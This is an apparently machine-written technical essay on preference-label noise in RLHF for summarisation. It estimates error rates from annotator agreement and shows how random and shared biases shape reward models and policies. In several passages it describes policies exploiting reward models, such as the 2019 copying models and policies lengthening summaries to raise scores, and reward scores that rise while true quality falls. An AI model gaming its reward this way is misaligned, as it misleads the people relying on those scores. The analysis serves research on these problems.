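In a test on 1,024 Reddit posts with three annotators each, the majority preferred the trained model's summary to the Reddit user's own on 96% of posts. But copying the first three sentences of the post, which needs no training, won 97% of the time against the same human summaries and 55% of the time against the model. A version of the model that first learned from human summaries copied whole sentences only 6% of the time, and it lost to the first model, which copied more, on 80% of posts.

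The annotators' preference for copied sentences was partly reasonable. Their instructions warned against invented information but not against copying, and a copied sentence usually stays true. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 were accurate for the copying model, 11 for the version that copied less, and 8 for the purely supervised model. The untrained model had sometimes copied, and those summaries tended to be accurate, so training reinforced copying.

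Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy explained why annotators also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. They concluded that the annotators were judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn. They suspected that annotators were working quickly by mainly checking whether a summary was copied, but they inferred this from the results and did not observe how the annotators worked. Length may also have contributed, because the researchers cut the model's summaries at between 55 and 75 tokens, while Reddit users had written theirs at any length.

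The shortcut was compatible with high agreement between annotators. Suppose each annotator prefers the model's summary with the same probability $p$ on every post, and the three vote independently. The majority then prefers it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is 96% when $p$ is about 0.88. Two such annotators agree on

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \approx 79\%$$

of the comparisons, more than the 72% in the 2020 training data. A researcher who preferred the human summary on half of the posts would agree with each of them only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Taking a majority vote makes matters worse here, because it turns an individual preference of 88% into a collective one of 96%.

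The quality checks were poorly suited to finding the problem. Trusted annotators supplied the answers to Scale's benchmark questions, so the questions couldn't expose a shortcut that those annotators also used. Both the benchmark questions and the 100 questions that the researchers answered used samples from the untrained model, which copied far less. New labels also went into training almost immediately, so by the time Scale could identify an unreliable annotator, the reward model had already learned from some of that person's choices.

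Copying did badly on Reddit posts in the 2020 project, which supports the idea that the earlier preference for it came from how the 2019 annotators worked. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 comparisons to find out why annotators still preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries. In 20 of them, annotators had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgments were reasonable.

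The researchers also had a mild preference for copying. For pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, they chose the summary that overlapped more with the post 62.3 ± 4.1% of the time, compared with 58.0 ± 1.2% for annotators. A preference for copying is therefore not in itself a sign of bad labels. The problem in 2019 was that annotators valued copying far more than the researchers did.

### Carelessness, skill and working conditions

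Some annotators don't try, or can't do the task well. In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowd workers judged which of two automatic summaries was closer to a human-written one. Of 160 workers, 39 failed quality checks, and because the researchers placed the checks at random, some workers never faced one. Individual answers matched the majority 50.3% of the time for summaries of student feedback, 47.6% for reviews and 46.3% for news, compared with 45.7% in a simulation of random clicking.

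Carelessness is only one possible reason for such low figures. The researchers point out that the comparisons were difficult, especially for reviews, where the summaries were about 200 words long. But random clicking does lower agreement quickly. If a quarter of annotators clicked at random between two summaries and the rest agreed with each other 80% of the time, overall agreement would be about 67%.

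Skilled annotators also disagree. For *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024), seven professional proofreaders each ranked three summaries for each of 100 articles, which took them 10 to 13 hours. Although the researchers encouraged long breaks to reduce fatigue, they found less agreement on factual accuracy for news articles than they had expected. They suggest that the proofreaders may have differed in their tolerance for small errors such as vague wording, or that checking facts is mentally demanding. On a second reading, proofreaders might catch errors they had missed through fatigue, but they would still differ in how strict they are.

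The design of the task also matters. *A Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparison* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) used a pilot study to examine how the user interface affects agreement on summary quality. Reading order is another design choice, and OpenAI had its annotators interpret the summaries before they saw the post.

Annotators' standards can also drift. In an early version of the 2019 project, annotators rated each summary from 1 to 10, and their ratings shifted as they got used to the output of the changing policy. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because an annotator who becomes stricter is stricter about both summaries and can still prefer the same one. But comparisons are affected when annotators' priorities change, for example if they come to prefer shorter summaries. Stiennon and colleagues expected such changes as new annotators joined and existing ones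 gained experience.

A recurring check asked annotators to compare a supervised model's summaries with the Reddit users' own. The results stayed steady, which makes a large change in annotators' taste less likely, but opposite changes could cancel out. For example, annotators might have become more forgiving of factual errors, which would favour the model, and also fonder of natural phrasing, which would favour the human writers.

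### AI annotators

Irrelevant details, such as the order of the summaries, can change which summary a language model chooses when it acts as an annotator. Lee and colleagues gave three sizes of PaLM 2 the same pairs of Reddit summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time, on 18% of pairs. The middle model did so on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

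The direction of the bias varied with model size. When the largest model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first 94% of the time. The middle and smallest models chose the second position in 91% and 99% of such cases. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces the effect but can't recover a preference between the summaries if the model chose by position alone.

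The wording of the prompt, which serves as written instructions, also affects the choices. Detailed instructions alone raised the largest model's agreement with humans by 1.3 points. Worked examples help human recruits, but even two of them lowered the model's agreement by about a point, and eight caused the much larger drop already mentioned. To check whether a poor choice of examples had caused the drop, the researchers ran ten trials, each adding one randomly chosen example to the plain prompt. The best trial only equalled the agreement rate with no example.

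Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. When Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaged the preferences, agreement with humans fell. Repeated answers come from the same training and prompt, so they tend to contain the same mistakes.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Gooding and Mansoor cite an established distinction between random variation and systematic disagreement. A finer division is useful for training on summary comparisons, because repeated votes have a different effect in each category.

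| Kind | Example | The same annotator judges the pair again | Many annotators vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | A tired annotator overlooks a false statement | Probably corrects the choice | The majority outvotes the error |
| Real ambiguity | Two summaries have equally serious flaws | Could choose either one | The vote stays close to even |
| Stable difference of taste | One annotator values brevity and another coverage | Makes the same choice | The result depends on who votes |
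| Shared bias | Annotators in 2019 favoured copied sentences | Makes the same choice | The majority for the wrong summary grows |

Annotators who share a bias depart from the researchers' standard but may hardly disagree with one another, so detecting the bias takes a judge from outside the group. To separate real ambiguity from differences of taste, researchers need either repeated judgements by the same person or many choices from each annotator. Modelling individual taste also requires many choices from each annotator.

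Bias, differences in taste and random error can share a cause. Annotators who all favour long summaries too much share a bias, and they also differ in taste if some favour length more than others. An AI annotator's preference for the first summary acts like random error when software shuffles the order, but it becomes a bias towards the newer model if that model's summary always comes first.

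## What an agreement rate says about the number of wrong labels

In the 2020 training data, two annotators disagreed on about 28% of the pairs they shared. If one summary in a pair is better, a disagreement produces one right label and one wrong one. Among 100 pairs with two labels each, disagreements therefore account for about 28 wrong labels out of 200, or 14%. Any pairs on which both annotators chose the worse summary add to this total, but nobody can count them from the votes alone, so estimating their number requires a model of how annotators make mistakes.

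### The flip model

The simplest model assumes that every pair has a correct answer, that every annotator reverses it with the same probability ε, and that annotators make their errors independently. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 gives $2A - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon)^2$, and therefore

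$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For an agreement rate of 72%, the square root of 0.44 is 0.663 and ε is 16.8%. Disagreements contribute 14 percentage points of this, and pairs on which both annotators are wrong contribute the other 2.8.

The 60.4% agreement rate for pairs from the feedback model gives a flip rate of 27%. Changing that agreement rate by one standard error in either direction gives flip rates from 21% to 35%.

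The equation has a second solution, 1 − ε. Annotators who are wrong 83% of the time agree as often as annotators who are right 83% of the time, so the formula works only if annotators are usually right.

### Correcting for chance

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what guessing would produce, as a share of the largest possible excess. If $A_0$ is the agreement rate under guessing,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

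With two equally likely options, κ is simply $2A-1$, or 0.44 for an agreement rate of 72%. Under the flip model it equals $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

For the four-option data from 2019, $A_0$ is 25%. The 46% agreement between annotators becomes a kappa of 0.28, the 61% between researchers becomes 0.48, and the 38% between a researcher and an annotator becomes 0.17. After this correction, the 2019 researchers agreed with one another about as well as the 2020 annotators did, although their raw agreement rates were 61% and 72%. The correction accounts for guessing but not for the greater difficulty of picking the best of four summaries.

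The flip model extends to four options if wrong choices are spread equally over the other three. Kappa is then $(1 - \tfrac{4}{3}\varepsilon)^2$, which gives error rates of 35% for the 2019 annotators and 23% for the researchers. Their raw disagreement rates were 54% and 39%.

A kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against such universal verbal categories, partly because an agreement measure's lowest possible value depends on the number of annotators and on how common each answer is. The word "moderate" also doesn't indicate how many labels are wrong.

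### The coin-toss model

A rival model explains the same 72% without any careless annotators. Suppose that a share $t$ of the pairs are so close that each annotator effectively tosses a coin, and that everyone agrees about the rest. Two annotators then disagree on half of the tossed pairs, so

$$A = 1 - \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = 2(1-A).$$

For 72% agreement, $t$ is 56%. Kappa is now $1-t$, the share of pairs with a unanimous answer.

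| Agreement rate | Kappa | Flip model: wrong labels | Coin-toss model: tossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.70 | 8% | 30% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 40% |
| 72% | 0.44 | 17% | 56% |
| 68.6% | 0.37 | 20% | 63% |
| 60.4% | 0.21 | 27% | 79% |

The number of wrong labels in the coin-toss model depends on whether one summary is better than the other when annotators toss. If the two are equally good, neither choice is wrong and the data contain no label noise. If one is better but annotators can't tell which, half of the tosses are wrong, or 28% of all labels.

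These two models are the extremes of a more general result. Take the majority opinion of all possible annotators as the standard, and let $e$ be the share of them who would choose against it on a given pair. If annotators vote independently, two random annotators disagree about that pair with probability $2e(1-e)$. Because $e$ is at most one half, this probability is at least $e$, so the average of $e$ cannot exceed the disagreement rate of 28%. The average also cannot be lower than the flip model's 16.8%, because a given average produces the most disagreement when $e$ is the same for every pair. Under independent voting, between 17% and 28% of labels therefore go against the majority opinion. The upper limit applies only when all disagreement comes from evenly divided pairs, which have no real majority.

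The two models have very different consequences for anyone who wants to keep only the reliable labels. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the general point that the same agreement score can correspond to very different reliabilities, depending on which items annotators disagree about. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that high overall agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for extracting some highly reliable data, and they develop a way to estimate the noise in the items annotators agree on.

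Suppose a project keeps only the summary pairs on which two annotators agree. Under the flip model, both annotators are wrong on 2.8% of all pairs, so 3.9% of the kept pairs have a wrong label. Under the coin-toss model, 28 of every 72 kept pairs, or 39%, are pairs on which the annotators' coin tosses happened to match.

### What happens with three votes

The models make different predictions about majority votes. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on the training pairs that enough annotators had labeled. Replacing a single label with the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

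Under the flip model, a majority of three is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3 \approx 7.5\%$$

when ε is 16.8%. The researchers' own labels are imperfect too. If a researcher and an annotator agree 72% of the time and the annotator's flip rate is 16.8%, the researcher's must be 16.8% as well. The majority and the researcher are then both right or both wrong with probability

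$$0.925 \times 0.832 + 0.075 \times 0.168 \approx 78\%.$$

Under the coin-toss model, the majority of three tosses is as random as a single toss, so agreement with the researchers stays at 72% however many people vote. The observed 77% is much closer to the flip model's prediction.

A mixture of the two models fits slightly better than either alone. In the flip model, using a majority vote of three annotators instead of a single annotator's label multiplies the chance-corrected agreement with an outside judge by $1 + D$, where $D$ is the rate at which two annotators disagree. With $D$ at 0.28, agreement would rise from 0.44 to 0.56, but it rose to 0.54, a factor of 1.23. In a mixture, some pairs are tosses and annotators sometimes flip the correct answer on the others. The factor of 1.23 then implies that two annotators disagree on 23% of the others, which corresponds to a flip rate of 13%.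 Tosses must make up about 19% of all pairs to bring total disagreement to 28%.

A small error in the 77% figure would change this estimate considerably, and Stiennon and colleagues report neither an error bar nor the number of pairs in the check. If the true figure were 75%, the share of tosses would be about 40%. A true figure of 79% would be higher than either model, or any mixture of the two, allows.

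Their tables of agreement rates, which include standard errors, provide a second test. For pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries, the tables show how often annotators agreed with the majority of at least three others. The coin-toss model predicts that this rate equals the agreement rate between two annotators, while the flip model predicts that it is higher.

| Summaries | Two annotators | Annotator and majority, flip model | Annotator and majority, observed |
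|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 76.9% | 73.1 ± 2.9% |
| 6.7B feedback model, Reddit | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 64.5% | 66.0 ± 7.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 72.5% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |

The majority did better in all four cases, but only the first row is precise enough to provide much evidence. Its gain of 5.8 points is a little over two standard errors if the two rates are independent. The predictions assume exactly three voters. With five, the flip model would predict 77% in the first row, above the observed rate, so a substantial share of tosses is still possible.

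For the smaller supervised model, researchers also agreed with the majority more often (84.4 ± 3.3%) than with a single annotator (77.7 ± 2.1%). The flip model predicts 86%, but it can't explain why the researchers agreed with each other so rarely on these pairs. The coin-toss model fits no better, since it predicts the same agreement rate for every combination of judges.

Neither model can be literally true. Agreement varied with the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the annotator, which conflicts with a single flip rate. The two pairs with 22 votes that Gooding and Mansoor print also conflict with one, because if every annotator had a flip rate of 17% on every pair, an 11 to 11 tie would occur about once in 3,500 pairs. Pairs probably range gradually from obvious to evenly balanced.

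### How many votes it takes

One label per pair gives no information about the flip rate. The order of the two summaries is arbitrary, so the first one wins about half the time under either model. A reward model trained on such labels will mispredict some held-out choices, but we can't tell from its error rate how many of those errors are its own mistakes and how many are the annotators'.

A second label for each pair of summaries gives the agreement rate, which both models can match. A third label adds no information if all three come from interchangeable annotators, because the average agreement rate already determines the share of unanimous votes. Three votes on two options are either unanimous, with all three pairs of annotators in agreement, or split 2 to 1, with one pair in agreement. If the average agreement rate is 72%, then 58% of three-way votes are unanimous under both models.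 The three-vote check above works because the researcher acts as a fourth judge.

With four votes per pair, the models come apart:

| Result of four votes | Flip model | Coin-toss model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 48% | 51% |
| 3 to 1 | 40% | 28% |
| 2 to 2 | 12% | 21% |

About 200 pairs with four independent votes each would usually be enough to distinguish these pure cases, but a realistic mixture would need more. This is a good reason to publish the vote splits as well as the average agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement.

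Repeated labels also make it possible to estimate a separate flip rate for each annotator. Suppose three annotators have labelled many of the same pairs, and write $c_{12}$ for twice the agreement rate of the first two minus 1. If their errors are independent, $c_{12} = (1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2)$, and similarly for the other two pairs of annotators. Combining the three equations gives

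$$(1-2\varepsilon_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If annotators 1 and 2 agree 80% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 75% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 70% of the time, their flip rates are about 7%, 15% and 21%.

The Dawid-Skene model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, extends this idea to many annotators who each label different items. A typical calculation starts with the majority vote on every pair and estimates each annotator's error rate against those votes. It then works out how likely each answer is, giving more weight to accurate annotators, and uses the new answers to estimate the error rates again. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle. For two options with the same error rate in both directions, an annotator's vote has a weight of

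$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_j}{\varepsilon_j}.$$

An annotator who is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85. One annotator of the first kind therefore outvotes two of the second.

For the OpenAI comparisons, the shared pool of questions could be used to estimate each annotator's flip rate, which could then be applied to the pairs that only that person labelled. A training method could use these rates to identify which labels are more likely to be wrong, but not to correct them, because a single vote from someone who is right more than half the time is still the best guess. The basic Dawid-Skene model also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, so when annotators choose at random between two similar summaries, it counts some of their choices as errors. Later versions also estimate the difficulty of each pair, which requires even more votes.

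### Why shared bias doesn't show up

All these calculations assume that annotators make errors independently. Suppose instead that on a share $b$ of the pairs, every annotator leans towards the summary that the researchers consider worse. Each annotator still votes against the group's preference with probability $\varepsilon$, so two annotators still agree with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. This probability does not depend on $b$, so the agreement rate, the estimated flip rate and the split of the votes would be the same whether $b$ were 0 or 40%.

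The Dawid-Skene model has the same weakness. It estimates each annotator's accuracy from how well they match the consensus, so it gives high weights to those who share the bias and a low weight to a careful annotator who doesn't. Similarly, if annotators discuss a difficult pair before voting, their agreement can rise and the estimated flip rate can fall, even if they have all settled on the worse summary.

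Labels from outside the group can reveal a shared bias. If annotators and researchers make independent errors around the same correct answers, the kappa between the two groups equals the square root of the product of the kappas within them. For 2019 this gives

$$\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.48} \approx 0.37,$$

which corresponds to 52% agreement between a researcher and an annotator. Ziegler and colleagues observed 38 ± 5%. The prediction has an error of about 2 points of its own, so the shortfall is roughly two and a half standard errors. This fits the shared preference for copied sentences, although these particular samples came from the untrained model, which copied less.

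The same calculation for 2020 shows no such shortfall. Agreement of 72% between annotators and 73% between researchers predicts 72 to 73% between the groups, and the estimate for the training data is 73 ± 3%. The comparison is rough because the researchers' figure comes from a narrower set of pairs. It also can't detect a bias that annotators and researchers shared, such as one the annotators picked up during training.

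### How accurate a reward model can be

Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it predicts a single annotator's choice. Under the flip model, a reward model can score higher on this test than the agreement rate between annotators. A perfect reward model always picks the better summary and misses only when the annotator was wrong, so it matches $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels. In the 2020 data that is 83%, while another annotator matches only 72% because that person makes errors too.

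Under the coin-toss model, no reward model can predict the tosses, so even a perfect one scores 72%, the same as an annotator. For a mixture of flips and tosses, the limit lies in between, and would be about 80% with the 19% of tosses estimated above.

On pairs from the smaller supervised model, OpenAI's 6.7B reward model matched annotators 70.8% of the time, about 2 points more often than they matched each other. The flip model puts the annotators' error rate on these pairs at 19.5% and the limit for a reward model at 80.5%. If the reward model has an error rate of $m$ and its errors are independent of the annotators', then

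$$(1-m)(1-0.195) + 0.195\,m = 0.708,$$

which gives $m \approx 16\%$. The reward model would be slightly more accurate than a single annotator but still wrong on about one pair in six. The difference between the two agreement rates is smaller than its standard error, however, so the data don't establish that the reward model was better than an annotator.

Further training could not have raised this reward model's accuracy if the coin-toss model is right, but could have added nearly 10 points if the flip model is. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, so a gain that large from data alone would take almost nine doublings, even if the trend continued. The majority choice of the other annotators matched an individual's choice 74.4% of the time on these pairs, which suggests there was some room for improvement.

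Testing the reward model against majority votes should give a clearer answer, because those labels contain fewer errors. If the error rate is 16%, the model should match a majority of three on 77% of these pairs. It matched 72.5 ± 3.8%, which is low but compatible with the prediction. The result could also mean that the reward model had learned some of the annotators' shared habits.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled 168 images, and pairs of annotators chose exactly the same label 57.6% of the time on average. A model acting as judge matched the majority label on 67.9% of the images. A judge can therefore agree with a group's consensus more often than the group's members agree with one another, even if it is no better at the task than they are.

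### The "20 to 40% noise" figure

Papers on noisy preference data often state that 20 to 40% of labels are wrong. One source of this range is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which defines noise as departure from a ground truth such as the judgement of domain experts. But the rates it collects from earlier work are mostly rates of disagreement between two fallible judges.

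Their only human entry is 19 to 37% for MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. These numbers match 100% minus the human agreement rates, which are 81% without ties and 63% with ties. Under the flip model, 81% agreement means that about 11% of labels are wrong. The formula assumes two options, so it doesn't apply to the 37%, which also counts a disagreement whenever one person calls a tie and the other doesn't.

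For Reddit summaries, Gao and colleagues give no noise rate for human labels. They give 22% for labels from an AI judge, citing Lee and colleagues, and 21.3 to 27% for reward models. The 22% comes from a test in which the AI judge, PaLM 2, agreed with individual annotators on 78% of pairs and disagreed on the rest. It would be the judge's error rate only if those annotators had never made a mistake. Assuming independent errors, the judge would have been wrong on 15% of pairs if the annotators were wrong on 10%, and on 8% if they were wrong on 17%. The annotators' error rate was probably below 17%, because the test included only confident choices.

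*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the range of 20 to 40%, applies it to both human and AI annotators, and models noise as random flips with a fixed probability. In its analysis of DPO, the flips are applied to clean labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so two clean labels for the same pair can differ. Annotators could therefore disagree 28% of the time even if the flip rate were zero. Using the disagreement rate as the flip rate counts ordinary differences of opinion twice, once in the clean labels and again as errors.

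Even without any such differences, disagreement of 20 to 40% between two annotators would correspond to flip rates of 11 to 28%. At a flip rate of 40%, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time, barely more often than by guessing. On pairs from OpenAI's feedback model, where agreement was lowest, annotators still chose the same summary about 60% of the time.

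## What wrong labels do to the trained model

The flip model implies that about one in six of the Reddit labels is wrong. How much this harms the trained model depends on how the errors are distributed. Random errors mainly weaken what the model learns, but if the errors follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern. The amount of data also matters, because a language model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones.

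### How hard a flipped pair pulls

In both DPO and reward-model training, each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-h)$, where $h$ is the model's margin in favour of the recorded winner. Suppose the model favours the better summary by a margin of 2. A correct label gives $h = 2$ and a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, while a wrong label gives $h = -2$ and a weight of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, which is about seven times as large. For a margin of $m$ in favour of the better summary, the ratio is $e^m$, so a wrong label gets the most weight on pairs that the model already judges correctly and confidently.

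The same weighting helps when the model is wrong and the label is right, because that pair also has a weight of 0.88 and corrects the model. The loss depends only on $h$, so it is the same in both cases.

Flipped pairs are usually in the minority, however. Take many similar pairs on which everyone would prefer the same summary, with a flip rate of ε. The correct labels push the margin up with a total force proportional to $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)$, and the wrong ones push it down with $\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$. The two forces balance when

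$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 1.59 for a flip rate of 17%. At a margin of 2, the flipped 17% of pairs would supply 60% of the total pull and drive the margin back down.

### Random flips with unlimited data

Opinion on real summaries is often divided even without errors. If a share η of clean labels favours summary A, the earlier formula for the share $q$ of recorded labels that do so can be rewritten as

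$$q = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(\eta - \tfrac12\big).$$

As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, $q$ lies on the same side of one half as η. With unlimited data, a model that can fit each pair separately would still prefer the right summary, but less strongly. A flip rate of 17% reduces a true preference of 0.9 to about 0.76, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.17. At the same flip rate, a preference of 0.6 becomes about 0.57, and the margin falls from 0.41 to 0.27. Large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones.

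For small margins, the flips multiply every score difference by $1-2\varepsilon$. In reinforcement learning, multiplying the reward by 0.66 (the factor when $\varepsilon = 0.17$) has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the drift penalty β by about 1.5. The policy stays closer to its starting point, and a developer could undo this by lowering β. Best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N sampled summaries, would be unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores.

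Wrong labels are more likely to change the ranking when a model has to give each summary a single score, because the shrunken margins no longer add up. Suppose A beats C by 4.1, while B beats D by 2 and D beats C by 2, so that A is slightly better than B. If annotators compare only these three pairs and the rate of wrong labels, ε, is 17%, the model learns a margin of about 1.5 for A over C. It learns margins of about 1.1 for B over D and for D over C, so it scores B about 2.2 above C and therefore above A. This can't happen if annotators compare every summary with every other equally often.

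Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets of chatbot responses. As they reversed more of the labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. On one dataset, reversing 30% of the labels also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. This suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident.

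Shen and colleagues describe reward models as robust because the models kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy when 30% of labels were reversed. But random guessing is right 50% of the time. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, guessing would reach 71% of that peak, and a model that kept 79% of it would be right only 55% of the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the margins using human choices between chatbot responses. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin. For a model with 2 billion, it took 33%. The formula predicts halving at 25% for small margins and at a lower percentage for large ones, so the larger model's margins shrank less than predicted. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

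### Random flips with limited data

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the errors don't average out within a pair. The model has to average over similar pairs instead. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, and each wrong label cancels a correct one. The useful part of the gradient is then $1-2\varepsilon$ times what clean labels would give, while the random scatter from pair to pair stays about the same. To recover the same precision, a project needs roughly

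$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many pairs. This approximation works best when the summaries are close in quality.

| Flip rate | Learned preference if the true one is 0.9 | Learned margin | Pairs needed to match one clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 17% | 0.76 | 1.17 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
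| 45% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 |

By this measure, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues report, with a flip rate of 17%, are equivalent to about 28,000 clean ones, a loss of 1.2 doublings of the data. They estimate that each doubling adds 1.1 points of accuracy, so random errors would have lowered the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.3 points. Noise matters much more in the last rows of the table, where going from 40 to 45% quadruples the data requirement.

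A model can also fit a wrong label by memorising it. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) measured this on Reddit summaries in *WARM*. They used the training pairs from the OpenAI project but had PaLM-L, a large Google model, choose the winners. They then swapped 25% of those labels and trained a small reward model on the full set. The model matched roughly 45 to 49% of the swapped labels. It matched about 77% of the correct labels on held-out pairs, so it would have matched only about 23% of the swapped labels without memorising any.

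The damage was greater on unfamiliar summaries. On a test set written by other models, accuracy was about 71%, compared with about 76% for reward models trained without swaps. This matters because the policy drifts towards unfamiliar summaries during reinforcement learning. The training schedule probably encouraged memorisation, because 10,000 steps of 128 pairs each amount to about 14 passes over the 92,858 pairs that Huang and colleagues count, whereas Stiennon and colleagues made a single pass.

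WARM, short for "weight averaged reward models", addresses this by training several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaging their parameters. The runs see the data in different orders and use slightly different settings, so each memorises different errors. Ramé and colleagues compared this with averaging the models' predictions. The parameter average matched fewer of the swapped labels, did slightly worse on the correct training labels, and did better on the unfamiliar summaries.

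Their explanation uses a simplified model of a network that learns separate features. If a share $p$ of runs learn a feature, averaging predictions gives it a weight proportional to $p$, and averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. Suppose 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a quirk that happens to fit some swapped labels. The useful feature then has 4.5 times the weight of the quirk with averaged predictions and about 20 times with averaged parameters.

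Averaging parameters reduced the damage from the swaps but didn't remove it. Ramé and colleagues also trained policies with these reward models and scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. With the same drift penalty, scores peaked at about 10 with the original labels and about 7 with 25% swapped. The policies trained on swapped labels also stayed closer to their starting model, as would be expected from shrunken margins, although those runs were shorter. With the original labels, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model on 79.4% of posts. The judge was the same kind of AI annotator that had labelled the training data.

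Wrong labels also make best-of-N selection less effective when data are limited. Wu had reward models choose among up to 64 chatbot responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices using the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Every model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who monitored only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

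Models do not fully memorise wrong labels, so these labels remain partly detectable during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses training signals to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, its average estimate was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time.

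Even perfect labels don't guarantee a good reward model. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one right response. For each prompt, an ideal annotator compared the right response with two random wrong ones. The reward model still deviated significantly from the optimum. The researchers attribute this to disturbances in training and gaps in the data, since the annotator never judged most of the wrong responses.

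### Shared bias

Suppose summary A is better than B by a score difference of 0.5, but B is longer and every annotator adds 0.8 to its score for length. Annotators then choose as if B were better by 0.3, and 57% of their votes go to B. A model with unlimited data learns exactly this preference, so the bias, unlike random flips, reverses the order of the summaries.

The reward model can learn a bias towards longer summaries without memorising anything, because the same rule applies to every pair. Training the policy can then make the problem worse, since the policy can easily raise its score by writing longer summaries. The copying models of 2019 learned to copy sentences through the same process.

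A model can learn most of the errors in its training labels when those errors follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) calculated a flip probability for each pair of chatbot responses from the pair's features and reversed the labels of pairs above a threshold. It tested four existing training methods, three of them designed for noisy labels, on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Accuracy was 97 to 99% with no flips, 82 to 88% with 20% of labels flipped, and 57 to 62% with 40% flipped. A model that learned every flip as if it were correct would score 80% and 60% in the last two cases, so the methods had learned most of the flips.

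Random errors can push a model towards simple cues, because they weaken the evidence for subtler ones. Wu found that the correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, although the two figures appear to be different measures of correlation. Labels with 50% random swaps carry no information about quality, so the preference for length at that level must come from the pretrained model or from chance in training.

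### Reddit summaries with 5 to 50% noise

Gao and colleagues ran the most systematic test of noise on summaries. They first trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to imitate Reddit users' summaries. For each post, they sampled eight summaries from this model and grouped them into four pairs. A gold reward model, based on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, determined which summary in each pair was better. The researchers then corrupted these labels, trained the model on them with DPO, and counted how often the gold model scored the trained model's summaries above the starting model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times and ran the same tests on chatbot dialogue.

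They produced errors in three ways, adjusting each to give error rates from 5 to 50%:

- Random noise reverses each choice with the same probability.
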